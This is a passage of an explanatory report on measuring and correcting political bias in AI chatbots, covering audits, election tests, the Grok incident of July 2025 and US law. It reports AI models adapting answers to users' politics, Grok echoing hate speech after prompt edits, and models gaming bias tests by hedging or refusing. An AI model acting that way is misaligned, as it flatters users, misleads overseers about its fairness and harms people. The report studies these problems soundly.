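The last column comes from a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions. The conservative sentence cut the share of Democratic-leaning answers by 28 to 62 percentage points, while the progressive sentence raised it by only 10 to 17 points. With the conservative sentence, every model ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Political Compass Test, GPT-5 moved from −1.07 to +0.47, and only GPT-4o stayed left of centre, at −0.50.

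Models can be sycophantic, adapting their answers to the user's beliefs, so a model with a left-leaning score may still give conservative users conservative answers. Sycophancy can also narrow the range of views in an answer. In tests with PluralEval, models' viewpoint coverage fell when they had information about the user's beliefs.

A model might also read the sentence as a request to answer like a conservative Republican, which Törnberg and Schimmel concede almost certainly contributes to the shift. Testers could reduce the ambiguity by revealing the user's politics in passing, for example in an earlier message about volunteering for a campaign. The wording of PARETO's charged prompts similarly made the user's side obvious.

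### Guessing the user, or running out of room?

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the conservative sentence mattered much more than the progressive one because models infer who is asking. When the researchers asked models to describe the likely user, 94% of the answers named a researcher, pollster or academic. When asked which option this person wanted to hear, the models named the one Democrats favour 75% of the time and the one Republicans favour 11% of the time. If a model already assumes a left-leaning user, stating that the user is a progressive Democrat adds little information.

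A ceiling effect could produce the same asymmetry without any guessing. In the example above, a model that already picks the leftmost option can't move further left, so its distance to Democrats stays at 0.20 after the progressive sentence. But a conservative sentence that makes it pick the rightmost option cuts its distance to Republicans from 0.65 to 0.35.

The shares of answers also have a ceiling of 100%, so a model that starts at 74%, near the middle of the reported range, can rise by at most 26 points but fall by up to 74. A rise to 89% is 58% of the possible increase, and a fall to 29% is 61% of the possible decrease. By this measure, the two sentences have about equally strong effects.

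Törnberg and Schimmel also found that the models furthest to the left by default tended to move furthest to the right for a conservative user (r = 0.80). This counts against the idea that left-leaning models resist conservative users. It doesn't help to choose between the guessing and ceiling explanations, because under both, a model that starts further left has further to move. With only six models, a correlation this strong would arise by chance about 6% of the time.

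A better test of the guessing explanation is to replace the supposed academic with someone else, as the researchers did on the 30 most divisive questions. Compared with the default, a student doing homework made almost no difference, while an "ordinary American" moved the answers right by 0.035 on the distance scale and a retiree by 0.032. The conservative Republican moved them by 0.47. If a guess about an academic user caused most of the default lean, the retiree should have removed much more of it.

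The models' own reports are also ambiguous, because a model that favours an option for other reasons may still report it as the one the user wants. The experiment is strong evidence that a user's stated politics change the answers, but much weaker evidence that the default lean comes from a guess about the user. Törnberg and Schimmel do not claim that the lean would vanish under a truly neutral prompt, and they doubt that such a prompt is easy to define.

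### How the neutral point moves between languages

Törnberg and Schimmel's questions were about American politics. Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026), in *Clash of Languages*, tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics, from immigration to public transport. A questionnaire written in one country may fit another badly, so they measured each model against its own arguments. For every combination of model, language and topic, which they call a cell, they took four steps:

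1. The model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten on a neutral request, each from a different prompt.
2. Three embedding models turned each passage into a list of numbers, with similar lists for passages of similar meaning.
3. A simple classifier learned which direction in those numbers separates the passages for the position from those against it.
4. The classifier placed the neutral passages along that direction, from −1 (like the case against) to +1 (like the case for). Their average is the cell's neutral point.

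With this method, the researchers don't have to decide what counts as left-wing in Thailand or Kenya. But a change in the arguments can look like a change in the neutral text. If a model hedges its arguments against immigration more in one language, its neutral passages in that language will resemble those arguments more, even if they are the same as in every other language. This could well happen, since in all 16 languages the models hedged more when arguing against a position than when arguing for it.

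Differences between combinations of language, topic and model made up 12% of all the variation in the roughly 25,000 neutral passages. Language accounted for 62% of that 12%, about five times as much as the model (12%), and topic accounted for 26%. As a share of all variation, however, language accounted for only about 7.4% and the model for about 1.4%.

Almost all of the language effect depended on the topic. It was largest on democracy and gender and smallest on renewable energy, and no language leaned the same way on every topic. A developer therefore can't correct a model's Greek answers by shifting them all by a fixed amount. Switching models wouldn't help much either, because all 11 models showed a similar pattern. The average pattern of ten models predicted the eleventh's with a correlation of 0.61.

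Part of that similarity may come from the translations. Claude Opus 4.7 translated the 1,770 short phrases used in the prompts only once, so an awkward phrase in Swahili would affect every model alike. The researchers also compared neutral prompts that used near-synonyms such as "about" and "regarding". Changing the word moved the neutral point by 0.163, compared with 0.284 for changing the language and 0.085 for changing the model. Translation could explain a good part of the language effect, but probably not all of it.

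Amayuelas and colleagues also graded pairs of opposing passages with Anthropic's rubric and found 14.5% of them uneven. In all 11 models, uneven pairs were most common on gender, immigration and climate change. Graders from three developers differed on the share of pairs that were even, from 86% to 97%, but agreed on which topics had the most uneven pairs.

### Why one answer proves so little

The other 88% of the variation was between neutral passages that shared a model, language and topic. The prompts for these passages differed in format and focus as well as wording. One might ask for a news article about crime prevention and policing, another for an editorial on crime prevention and rehabilitation.

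Amayuelas and colleagues attribute the variation to the prompts' wording, because the variation stayed the same when they set the models to always give their most probable text. This goes a little too far, since by their own estimate the prompts explain at most 45.3% of the variation within cells. Some of the rest may be measurement error, because the classifier places individual passages only roughly.

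Whatever the cause, a tester needs many prompts before an average means much. From the two shares, the expected correlation between a cell's average and a repeat with n new prompts is

reliability = 12 / (12 + 88/n)

One passage per cell gives a reliability of 0.12, and ten give 0.58. Reaching 0.90 would take 66. The formula predicts 0.41 for five passages, close to the correlation of 0.40 found when each cell's ten passages were split into two halves. Because results for single cells are unreliable, the researchers draw conclusions only from averages over many cells. A journalist who asks one question in two languages and gets different answers has probably found an effect of wording or chance rather than of language.

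### What ChatGPT's memory changes

A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have information about a user's politics even if the user doesn't mention them in the current one. To measure the effect of this memory, researchers at Princeton University recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races, just before the November 2026 midterm elections. The Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) gives their preliminary results.

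Participants installed a browser extension that used their own accounts to ask ChatGPT about candidates, the government, local news and voting. It asked each question twice with memory on and twice with memory off. Two models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without access to the memory setting.

As in the name-swap tests, the repeats provide a noise floor. The researchers calculated

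memory effect = average gap between answers in different settings − average gap between answers in the same setting

If answers with memory on and off differ by 0.9 points on average, and two answers with the same memory setting differ by 0.8, memory accounts for only 0.1 points of the difference. That is about the size of the measured effect, which was 0.12 standard deviations. Memory also moved answers toward the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT endorsed a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to questions about voting, both with memory on.

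A small average change can hide large changes for a few people. An average shift of 0.1 points could come from every answer moving by 0.1, or from one answer in twenty moving by two points. In one published example, a Democrat in Michigan whose main concern was protecting democracy got an answer rated 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer recommended the Democratic candidate and was rated −3.

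The change seems to come mainly from what the answers emphasise. The researchers found no substantial difference in tone or sources. They did find that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often (quoted in Tameez, 2026, *What does ChatGPT say about the election?*).

These effects look tiny beside the swings that Törnberg and Schimmel produced, but the two studies used different scales and very different tasks. Törnberg and Schimmel had users state their party before a multiple-choice question, while the Princeton study relied on what ChatGPT had retained from real conversations and let it answer freely. The Princeton comparison may also miss some personalisation, because models often have access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off. The sample included only people willing to install the extension, and the Algorithms+Elections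 Project warns that its numbers may change. For now it is the best evidence on what ordinary users see, and it suggests a small shift in emphasis.

### Forcing a model to vote

A far more dramatic result came in October 2026 from a test that used an API, an interface that lets programmers send requests to a model without going through the consumer app. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026), a team called Convovo asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American races. Convovo told the models to give one name and not to hedge. Each model could search the web and answered three times per race.

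| | GPT-6.1 Sol | Grok 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 1,437 | 1,437 |
| Refusals | 313 | 375 |
| Answers naming a Democrat or Republican | 1,111 | 1,038 |
| Of these, for the model's more frequent party | 1,082 Democrats (97%) | 952 Republicans (92%) |

The percentages leave out refusals and other candidates. As a share of all answers, GPT chose a Democrat 75% of the time and Grok chose a Republican 66% of the time. Forced choices also don't show how strong a preference is. A model that slightly favoured one party in every race would name that party's candidate every time, just as a strongly partisan model would.

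The setup made a large difference. When Convovo turned off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, and GPT did so in 43. Because Convovo changed both the search setting and the information in the prompt, we can't tell which change caused the refusals.

OpenAI objected that tests through the developer interface do not represent the experience of using ChatGPT. Convovo's own checks support this, because the ChatGPT and Grok apps refused to answer the same question. The Princeton audit also supports it, because endorsements were extremely rare. But other companies build products on the developer interface, and a voter-guide app that pressed GPT to name a candidate might well get a Democrat. The result therefore still applies, but only to those products.

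Even the developer interface may add hidden text to what a tester sends the model. Every request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens, or pieces of text, that Convovo had not written and could not read or remove. If that text contained instructions about politics, the test measured their effect as well as the model's own behavior.

### Writing tasks in the Swedish election

People seldom order a chatbot to vote. More often they ask for help with writing, which is what Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, tested before Sweden's parliamentary election in September 2026. They took 107 policy proposals from popular Swedish voting guides, such as introducing an aviation tax, and combined them with 77 writing tasks based on real user requests. Each request was neutral, for the proposal or against it, which gave

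107 × 77 × 3 = 24,717 prompts per model

and 148,302 texts from six models. The researchers classified each text's stance and compared the models' positions with those of the eight parties in parliament.

All six models were closest to the Social Democrats, a centre-left party. But after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found that no model was significantly closer to one party than to another, and they concluded that none had a clear favourite. The agreement among the models may hint at a shared political bias, but it could also arise without one, because a party with moderate positions on many issues will be fairly close to any model that writes balanced texts.

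The chatbots differed more clearly on single issues. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles, ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent texts more often, and Grok differed from the others on migration, crime and gender. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, said Grok's texts reflected more of Elon Musk's values, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026).

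The models largely complied when the researchers told them to argue for or against a proposal. Responses to the neutral requests are therefore the most informative about slant, since the others mainly show that a model can follow instructions. The researchers also left out chat history, which they plan to examine next.

The Swedish results look much milder than Convovo's, probably more because of the tasks than the countries. An essay can include arguments from several parties, while a vote can go to only one. To find out whether Swedish politics itself makes a difference, a tester would have to use the same kinds of task for both countries.

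### How web search changes the answer

When web search is on, a model's answer also depends on the pages it finds. For 18 days before the midterms, Miyazaki and Thompson asked five models the same question about each of the 35 Senate races and recorded more than 15,750 answers (*Inside AI's election news diet*, 2026). Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations were to government websites and almost a fifth to candidates' own sites. More than half of Claude's citations were to news, and it almost never cited campaign or government sites.

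Searching can introduce a slant that the model did not already have. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested seven chatbots with election prompts involving twelve partisan sites that look like local newspapers, six on each side. *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (Novaknown, 2026) reports that 81 of the 168 answers (48.2%) cited at least one of these sites. Only one answer told the user that a site was partisan.

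Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the chatbots' answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. The gap could come from a slant in the chatbots or from the supply of articles, since NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published far more during the period. To separate the two causes, a tester would have to compare how often the chatbots cited each side with how many relevant articles each side had available.

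The rates for individual chatbots ranged from 29.2% for Grok to 70.8% for ChatGPT. These percentages are consistent with 24 answers per chatbot. If that was the sample size, the 95% range for ChatGPT is roughly 50% to 85%, so most of the ranking is uncertain. The overall rate is probably also higher than it would be for ordinary election questions, because the prompts involved these sites. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem, since it sells a browser extension that labels sources in chatbot answers. But anyone can check whether an answer names a partisan site and fails to identify it as partisan, without relying on NewsGuard's opinion of the answer.

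Sources can affect which party a chatbot recommends. For Japan's election in February 2026, Miyazaki and Hall gave five models invented voter profiles that varied by gender, region and policy views, and asked them to choose from eleven parties. Policy views affected the recommendations most, and all five models recommended the Japanese Communist Party for left-leaning profiles. Stanford APARC's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* attributes the results to the sources the models could access. If so, a change in one website's access rules could alter a model's advice without any change to the model.

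### What an audit should vary and report

An audit should vary the user, the language, the wording and the product. Testing every combination sounds impractical, but it need not be. With 100 questions, three kinds of user (liberal, conservative and unstated), four languages, ten wordings and two search settings, a tester would need

100 × 3 × 4 × 10 × 2 = 24,000 answers per model

That is slightly fewer than Bruinsma and colleagues collected. Consumer apps are harder to test on this scale, but a smaller study in real accounts, like the Princeton one, can show whether the main results also hold there.

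Averaging over all those users would hide sycophancy. Suppose that slant runs from −1 (left) to +1 (right). Model A scores −0.6 with liberal users and +0.6 with conservative ones, while Model B scores 0 with both. Each model has an average of 0, but

user gap = slant with conservative users − slant with liberal users

is 1.2 for Model A and 0 for Model B. Törnberg and Schimmel recommend reporting both the default result and how far it moves, because the default alone says little about what users with known politics will see. The same goes for languages and topics.

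Refusals should also be reported separately from slant, as Convovo's results showed, and so should accuracy. In a study by the company Forum AI, chatbots' answers about elections "failed on accuracy, bias, or source selection 90% of the time", according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% contained a factual error, but the combined figure doesn't show how many were biased. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) reports accuracy by itself, so readers can't mistake an error such as a wrong deadline for political bias. Complete and correct answers ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for GPT-5.5.

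An audit should state the exact model, the date, whether it used an app or a developer interface, and the settings for memory and search. Products can change while a test is running. States United's *AI and Elections* reports that Google AI began replacing its written summaries with lists of links in early February 2026, during a study of voter questions. The new format appeared more often for election questions than for some others, so an average of the answers from before and after the change would have described neither version of the product. The *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) could catch such changes because it put more than 12,000 questions to 12 models almost every day from July to November.

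## How are systems corrected after a test, and what can go wrong?

A developer whose model fails a bias test can edit the system prompt, fine-tune the model to match written traits, reward it for balanced answers, or change its training data. Editing the system prompt is the quickest of these fixes and the easiest to undo.

| Correction | When it takes effect | How long it lasts | What outsiders can see |
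|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the system prompt | Within hours | Until the next edit, and only in products that use the prompt | The full text, if the company publishes it |
| Fine-tuning toward written traits | After a training run and a new release | Until later training changes it | The traits, if published, but not their effect |
| Rewarding balanced answers | After a training run and a new release | Until later training changes it | The scoring rules, if published |
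| Changing the data | After the developer has collected or relabelled data and retrained | Until the developer trains on different data | Usually nothing, unless the data are open |

### Editing the system prompt

Anthropic regularly updates Claude's system prompt. The version in use in November 2025 included instructions to avoid giving unsolicited political opinions and to use neutral terms rather than loaded ones. Anthropic says the prompt can make a substantial difference but is "not a foolproof method". The prompt also applies only to Anthropic's own apps. Companies that build products on the developer interface write their own instructions and need not follow these standards.

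Telling a model to be neutral reduces the slant readers perceive, but it can also make answers less useful. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*. They asked models to praise or criticise 50 pairs of opposing subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights. A model grader scored whether the two answers in a pair used similar rhetoric and how fully each answer followed the request.

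When the researchers added Anthropic's published prompt to Claude Opus 4.7, its score for consistent rhetoric rose from 39.3% to 50.8%, but its score for helpfulness fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. The average of the two hardly changed (51.8% to 51.6%). A developer who measured only rhetoric would have counted this as a success and missed the drop in helpfulness.

### The Grok incident of July 2025

In May 2025, someone at xAI changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation, bypassing the company's review process. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that xAI responded by tightening its reviews and publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

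The worse incident came two months later. Elon Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media", and over the July 4 weekend xAI added instructions to the public prompt. Grok was to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to PBS's *Why does the AI-powered chatbot Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Fortune (2025) notes that the second instruction applied only to claims Grok could substantiate. On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

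xAI blamed a different change. In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company said that a code update at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions. xAI removed parts of the instructions in experiments to find the cause, and named three lines. They told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and that it should reply "just like a human" and be engaging. As a result, xAI said, Grok echoed hate speech in a thread when it should have refused. The update ran for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot. xAI then deleted the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

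None of the three lines mentions Jews or Hitler, and someone who only read them might well have approved them. Running the bot on a few threads with extremist posts would have been a better check.

The published prompts did not help outsiders much either. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about offending people was missing from their history. He recommended that xAI update the public copy automatically whenever it changes the live prompt. Without a complete record, nobody outside xAI can tell how much of Grok's behaviour came from the old lines and how much came from the instructions xAI added on purpose that weekend.

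xAI withdrew the "politically incorrect" prompt after the incident, but by July 15 it had restored an earlier version that gave Grok the same permission, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*.

In the same month, users found that the new Grok 4 often searched for Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions. xAI added a line to the prompt telling the model to rely on "independent analysis", with a note that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works" (The Decoder (2025)). It is sensible to use a prompt this way, as a temporary patch while the model itself is being fixed, which takes longer.

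### Grok's slant since then

The New York Times measured the effect of the prompt changes by asking Grok 41 political questions through the developer interface, repeating them with system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. By July 11, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, particularly on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A business version without these prompts gave more neutral answers.

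Later tests place Grok on different sides of the political spectrum depending on the task. In Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, Grok had moved to the right on the Political Compass Test but was classified as an "establishment liberal" by a Pew Research Center quiz. Phan and colleagues had models choose between American policy proposals and placed them on a scale where leading Democrats score about −10 and leading Republicans about +10. Grok 4.3 scored +3.0, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0 and GPT-5.5 scored −8.0.

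The Washington Post's 30-word test of the same version had different results. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, reports that Grok 4.3 gave more right-leaning answers than any of the other five models, but gave wholly left-leaning answers even more often, in 40% of cases. On trans rights, it gave only right-leaning arguments. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that someone intervened on that topic, since the answer matches Musk's public position. Intervention is possible, but the answer alone cannot prove it.

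A good score also doesn't guarantee that the next version will score well. Grok 4 scored 96% on Anthropic's paired prompts in November 2025. When Phan and colleagues ran the same prompts on Grok 4.3, it scored 53%, while four other leading models scored between 82% and 91%. The size of the drop is uncertain because the two tests used different graders and Anthropic had run Grok 4 with its system prompt. But the gap between Grok 4.3 and the other models in the later test is far too large to be due to chance.

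### Training toward stated traits

Training can change how a model behaves even without a system prompt. In character training, Anthropic writes down traits it wants Claude to have and uses reinforcement learning to reward answers closer to them. It has trained models on political traits since early 2024. In one, Claude tries to answer so that someone could "neither identify me as being a conservative nor liberal". Another begins, "I do not generate rhetoric that could unduly alter people's political views".

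The second trait is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own test, which includes requests for persuasive essays. A model that followed the trait literally would refuse to write the essays or weaken them with caveats. Much depends on how "unduly" is interpreted in training, which outsiders cannot see.

Anthropic calls character training experimental and says it often revises the traits. It has not reported how Claude would score without character training, so how much the method contributes is unknown. Training as a whole can have a large effect, since Claude Mythos 5.1 was highly even-handed without a system prompt.

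### Rewarding balanced answers

A developer can also reward balance directly. Phan and colleagues did this with Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, a small open model, using about 1,000 training prompts. For half of them, a model grader compared each answer with a left-leaning and a right-leaning example on the same topic. Answers midway between the two earned the most. To stop the model from collecting this reward by saying very little, the researchers multiplied it by a score for helpfulness:

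reward = balance × helpfulness

Suppose a vague answer scores 1.0 for balance and 0.2 for helpfulness, while a fuller but slightly slanted one scores 0.5 and 0.6. Adding the scores would favour the vague answer, 1.2 to 1.1, but multiplying them favours the fuller one, 0.30 to 0.20. For the other half of the prompts, the reward depended only on helpfulness.

The model's score for consistent rhetoric rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, and its score for helpfulness from 51.6% to 95.1%. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers in training and GPT-5.5 graded them in the test, so the gains did not come only from fitting one grader's preferences. But both graders used the same list of 38 rhetorical techniques, so Anthropic's paired prompts are a more independent check. On those prompts, the model's score rose from 82% to 98% and its refusal rate fell from 4% to zero.

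Gemini also wrote the left-leaning and right-leaning examples. If it made the right-leaning ones more extreme, the midpoint would lie too far to the right. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the trained model would then learn to treat that midpoint as balanced.

The other problem is that some pairs in their test are poor matches. One pair consists of a request for evidence that systemic racism is good and a request for evidence that rugged individualism is good. A model could get a perfect score on that pair only by praising both equally, which would be false balance.

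### Changing or labelling the data

Changing the training data is the slowest repair because developers then have to train the model again. They can remove slanted documents, add missing viewpoints or give some examples more weight. Ceron and colleagues found that a model's leanings match those of its training data, but they did not test whether different data would change the model's leanings. A small experiment has since shown that different fine-tuning data can change them.

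Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, asked whether a model can learn to be even-handed from slanted answers if it knows how each answer is slanted. They worked in three steps:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered thousands of paired political requests in the style of four editors, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The progressive editors gave progressive requests strong answers and conservative requests weak ones, and the conservative editors did the reverse.
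2. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on these answers. One group of copies saw a label describing the editor's slant before each request. A baseline group saw no labels, and a control group saw labels shuffled at random.
3. They tested the models on Anthropic's 1,350 pairs. The models trained with labels now saw one that had never appeared in training, "UNBIASED", which described equal rigour toward all political views.

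| Model | Even-handedness | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 82.0% | 8.7% |
| Slanted answers, no labels | 49.8% | 3.8% |
| Slanted answers, shuffled labels | 49.4% | 3.5% |
| Slanted answers, correct labels | 64.8% | 0.5% |

The shuffled labels made no difference, so the improvement came from the information in the correct labels, not from the extra text in the prompt. But the correct labels recovered only 15.0 of the 32.2 points lost because of the slanted answers. A developer who already has a fairly even-handed model would do better to leave the slanted answers out. The method is more useful when all the available feedback is slanted and the developer knows the direction of the slant.

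Harris and colleagues call the results directional, because Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the answers and a closely related model had written the training data. They also tried the method on sycophancy, using simple addition problems. The share of wrong sums that the model accepted as correct fell from 47.9% to 21.6% on average, but the training worked in only six of nine runs. The model also followed whichever label it saw, so anyone who can edit the prompt could request a slanted answer as easily as a balanced one.

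### Overshooting and side effects

A correction can go too far, as Google's did with Gemini's pictures. A test that measures bias in only one direction will miss this. *StereoSet*, a test of stereotypes, avoids the problem by recording how often a model prefers a stereotyped sentence to one that contradicts the stereotype. The ideal is 50%, and the fairness part of the score is

fairness = min(S, 100 − S) / 50

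where S is the percentage of stereotyped choices. If a correction moves S from 60 to 40, the fairness score is 0.8 both before and after. A developer who looked only at the fall in stereotyped choices would report a large improvement, although the model now has an equally strong preference the other way.

Fixing one bias can also worsen another. In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) applied four quick corrections to ten models, with each correction aimed at a single kind of stereotype, such as gender or race. Some corrections reduced the targeted bias, but they frequently increased other biases or made the models less coherent.

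Averages can hide this damage. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) used multiple-choice questions to train three small models to avoid gender bias. Some questions give too little information to answer. For example, one describes parents choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher and asks who is good at the job. The correct answer is "Not answerable".

Across all questions, accuracy rose for every characteristic tested, including age, race and religion. But on questions with too little information, all three models became significantly worse when the subject was physical appearance, and Llama 3.1 also became worse on sexual orientation and disability. Some of the improvement was misleading, because the training had taught Mistral 7B to answer in the required format more often.

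Side effects are sometimes good. Phan and colleagues estimated how many lives from one group their model would trade for lives from another. Before training, its valuation of White people typically differed from its valuations of other racial groups by a factor of about 38. Afterwards the factor was about 3, although the training had targeted political rhetoric. Since good and bad side effects are both hard to predict, a developer has to repeat every test after each correction, including those the model had already passed.

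### Training to the test

A model can also improve on a test without becoming fairer. If the test rewards acknowledging opposing views, the model can add "this is a complex issue" to every answer. Phan and colleagues warn that rewarding only balanced rhetoric pushes a model toward hedging and refusal, while rewarding only helpfulness teaches it to adopt whatever position the user requests. Measuring both makes the test harder to game, but a model can still learn the test's specific topics and phrasings.

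Brookings complains that developers' own tests are too opaque for outsiders to know whether companies can game them. Anthropic published its test, which lets outsiders inspect it but also lets any developer train on its prompts.

A hidden test, with new prompts that the training team never sees, can reveal when a correction works mostly on the public test's prompts. Suppose a model scores 88% on the public test and 87% on the hidden one. After a correction, it scores 98% and 90%. It gained 10 points on the public test but only 3 on the hidden one, so about 7 points of the improvement probably do not extend beyond the public prompts. Comparing the gains is safer than comparing the final scores, because the hidden prompts may be harder.

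### A workable routine

A fixed test lets a developer compare models over time, but its topics go out of date. Anthropic acknowledges that the importance of political topics keeps changing and that its test does not anticipate new debates. Developers can replace some topics each year and still compare models if they run the old and new versions of the test on the same model. If that model scores 95% on the old version and 92% on the new one, a later model's score of 92% on the new version is not a sign of decline.

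Samples of real conversations can reveal problems that no test writer thought of, but they have to be large enough to detect a change. With 1,000 political conversations a month, the margin of error for a change in the rate of biased answers is about 1.5 percentage points, so a rise from 2% to 4% would be detectable but a rise from 2% to 3% would not.

User reports are faster, but they come from the people who complain the most. In June 2025 an X user objected when Grok said that right-wing violence in the United States tends to be deadlier, a claim that several studies support. Musk promised a fix. When the Times ran the July 6 prompt, Grok said that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. Developers should therefore respond to a complaint by testing the disputed answer and the answer to the same question with the political sides swapped, and correct the system only if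 the test finds a fault.

The developer also needs to be able to reproduce the reported behavior. Google and OpenAI told the Post that they could not replicate the one-sided answers it had reported. The newspaper had published its code and instructions to the models, which gives the companies a way to look for the cause. Reports from ordinary users rarely include that much detail.

A dated public record of changes lets outsiders trace a shift in answers to its cause. The Times could reconstruct Grok's shift only because it had xAI's earlier prompts. The record should cover prompt edits, new model versions, and changes to the tests.

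### What developers have published

Anthropic came closest to this routine in 2026, when it published even-handedness scores for successive models and rescored older models when it changed the test. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) notes that Anthropic also publishes the system prompts for its apps and has committed to logging changes, although the published text leaves out the descriptions of Claude's tools. The scores come from public test prompts, so they cannot show how much of the improvement would carry over to a hidden test.

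xAI has a public collection of Grok's prompts on GitHub. That record has limits too, since Convovo's requests to Grok included hidden text.

OpenAI said in 2025 that it had built its political bias test to track objectivity continually, but Brookings notes that the company gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test. OpenAI's 2026 release notes record changes to the *Model Spec*, but the *Model Spec* does not show the instructions that ChatGPT receives. As of November 2025, Future of Life Institute had found no published system prompts, which contain such instructions, for the leading models of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Without these prompts, someone who notices a change in a chatbot's political answers cannot tell whether the company edited an instruction or retrained the model.

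## Do laws and government rules judge intent or output?

Companies mostly choose which tests to run and which instructions to publish. A law or government contract can take that choice away, but its writers must first define what counts as a violation. Under some rules, that depends on what a developer or employer intended, and under others, on what its system did. An output audit is much better evidence of what a system did than of intent.

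### One hiring rule, two legal tests

US employment law covers both intent and output. Disparate treatment means treating people differently on purpose because of a trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that has unequal effects and that the employer cannot justify. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in 1971, in a case about a power company that required diplomas and test scores without showing that the jobs needed them. Congress wrote it into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

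Suppose a warehouse uses software that rejects job applicants with a gap of more than six months in their employment history. It accepts 100 of 200 men but only 60 of 200 women, because more of the women have taken time off to care for children. A rejected woman who claims disparate treatment would have to show that the employer adopted the rule because it would keep women out. If she claims disparate impact instead, she can start by showing the difference in acceptance rates. The employer must then show that the rule is related to the job and necessary for the business. Even if it does, she can still win by identifying an equally effective practice with less unequal results that the employer refused to adopt.

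The usual test of selection rates is the four-fifths rule, from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978. A group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. In the warehouse, the rates are 30% and 50%, a ratio of 0.60, and chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times.

The rule is only a rough guide. Under the same guidelines, a smaller difference can count if it is significant, and a larger one may not if there were few applicants. The result also depends on whether the auditor compares acceptances or rejections. If software accepts 98% of men and 90% of women, the ratio of acceptance rates is 0.92, which passes, even though women are five times as likely to be rejected.

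A counterfactual test would find nothing wrong with the warehouse's software, because changing an applicant's sex but not the employment gap never changes the decision. Comparing selection rates reveals the problem. Conversely, if a model accepts 50% of men and 47% of women with identical applications, the ratio of 0.94 looks acceptable, but a large enough name-swap test would show that the model treats women worse. An auditor therefore needs to know which legal claim the evidence is for before choosing a test.

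Neither test shows motive. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's disparate-impact claims against Workday, which sells hiring software, to proceed but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. US courts have not settled whether a preference that a model learned from data, and that nobody wanted, counts as an employer's intent.

Federal employment law does not protect political opinion in private workplaces or cover what chatbots tell their users. American rules on political slant come mainly from the government's power to choose what it buys.

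### What the federal order forbids

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025). It limits federal agencies to language models developed under two principles. The first, truth-seeking, applies to outputs, requiring models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.

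The second principle, ideological neutrality, requires models to be nonpartisan tools that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers also must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into a model's outputs, unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily find out about them.

The word "intentionally" makes the second part a test of intent. Even a strong lean would not violate it if the model picked it up from its training text. The second part also exempts judgments that users can find out about, and vendors may comply by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. A developer could therefore give a model a political view on purpose, disclose it and satisfy this part of the principle, though probably not the requirement that the model be neutral.

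The order's first example is a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in pictures, which closely matches the Gemini case. Google said it had wanted variety, not false history. That would count as intentional encoding if a developer only has to intend the tuning, but not if it has to intend the result. An output test would find the pictures wrong whatever Google intended.

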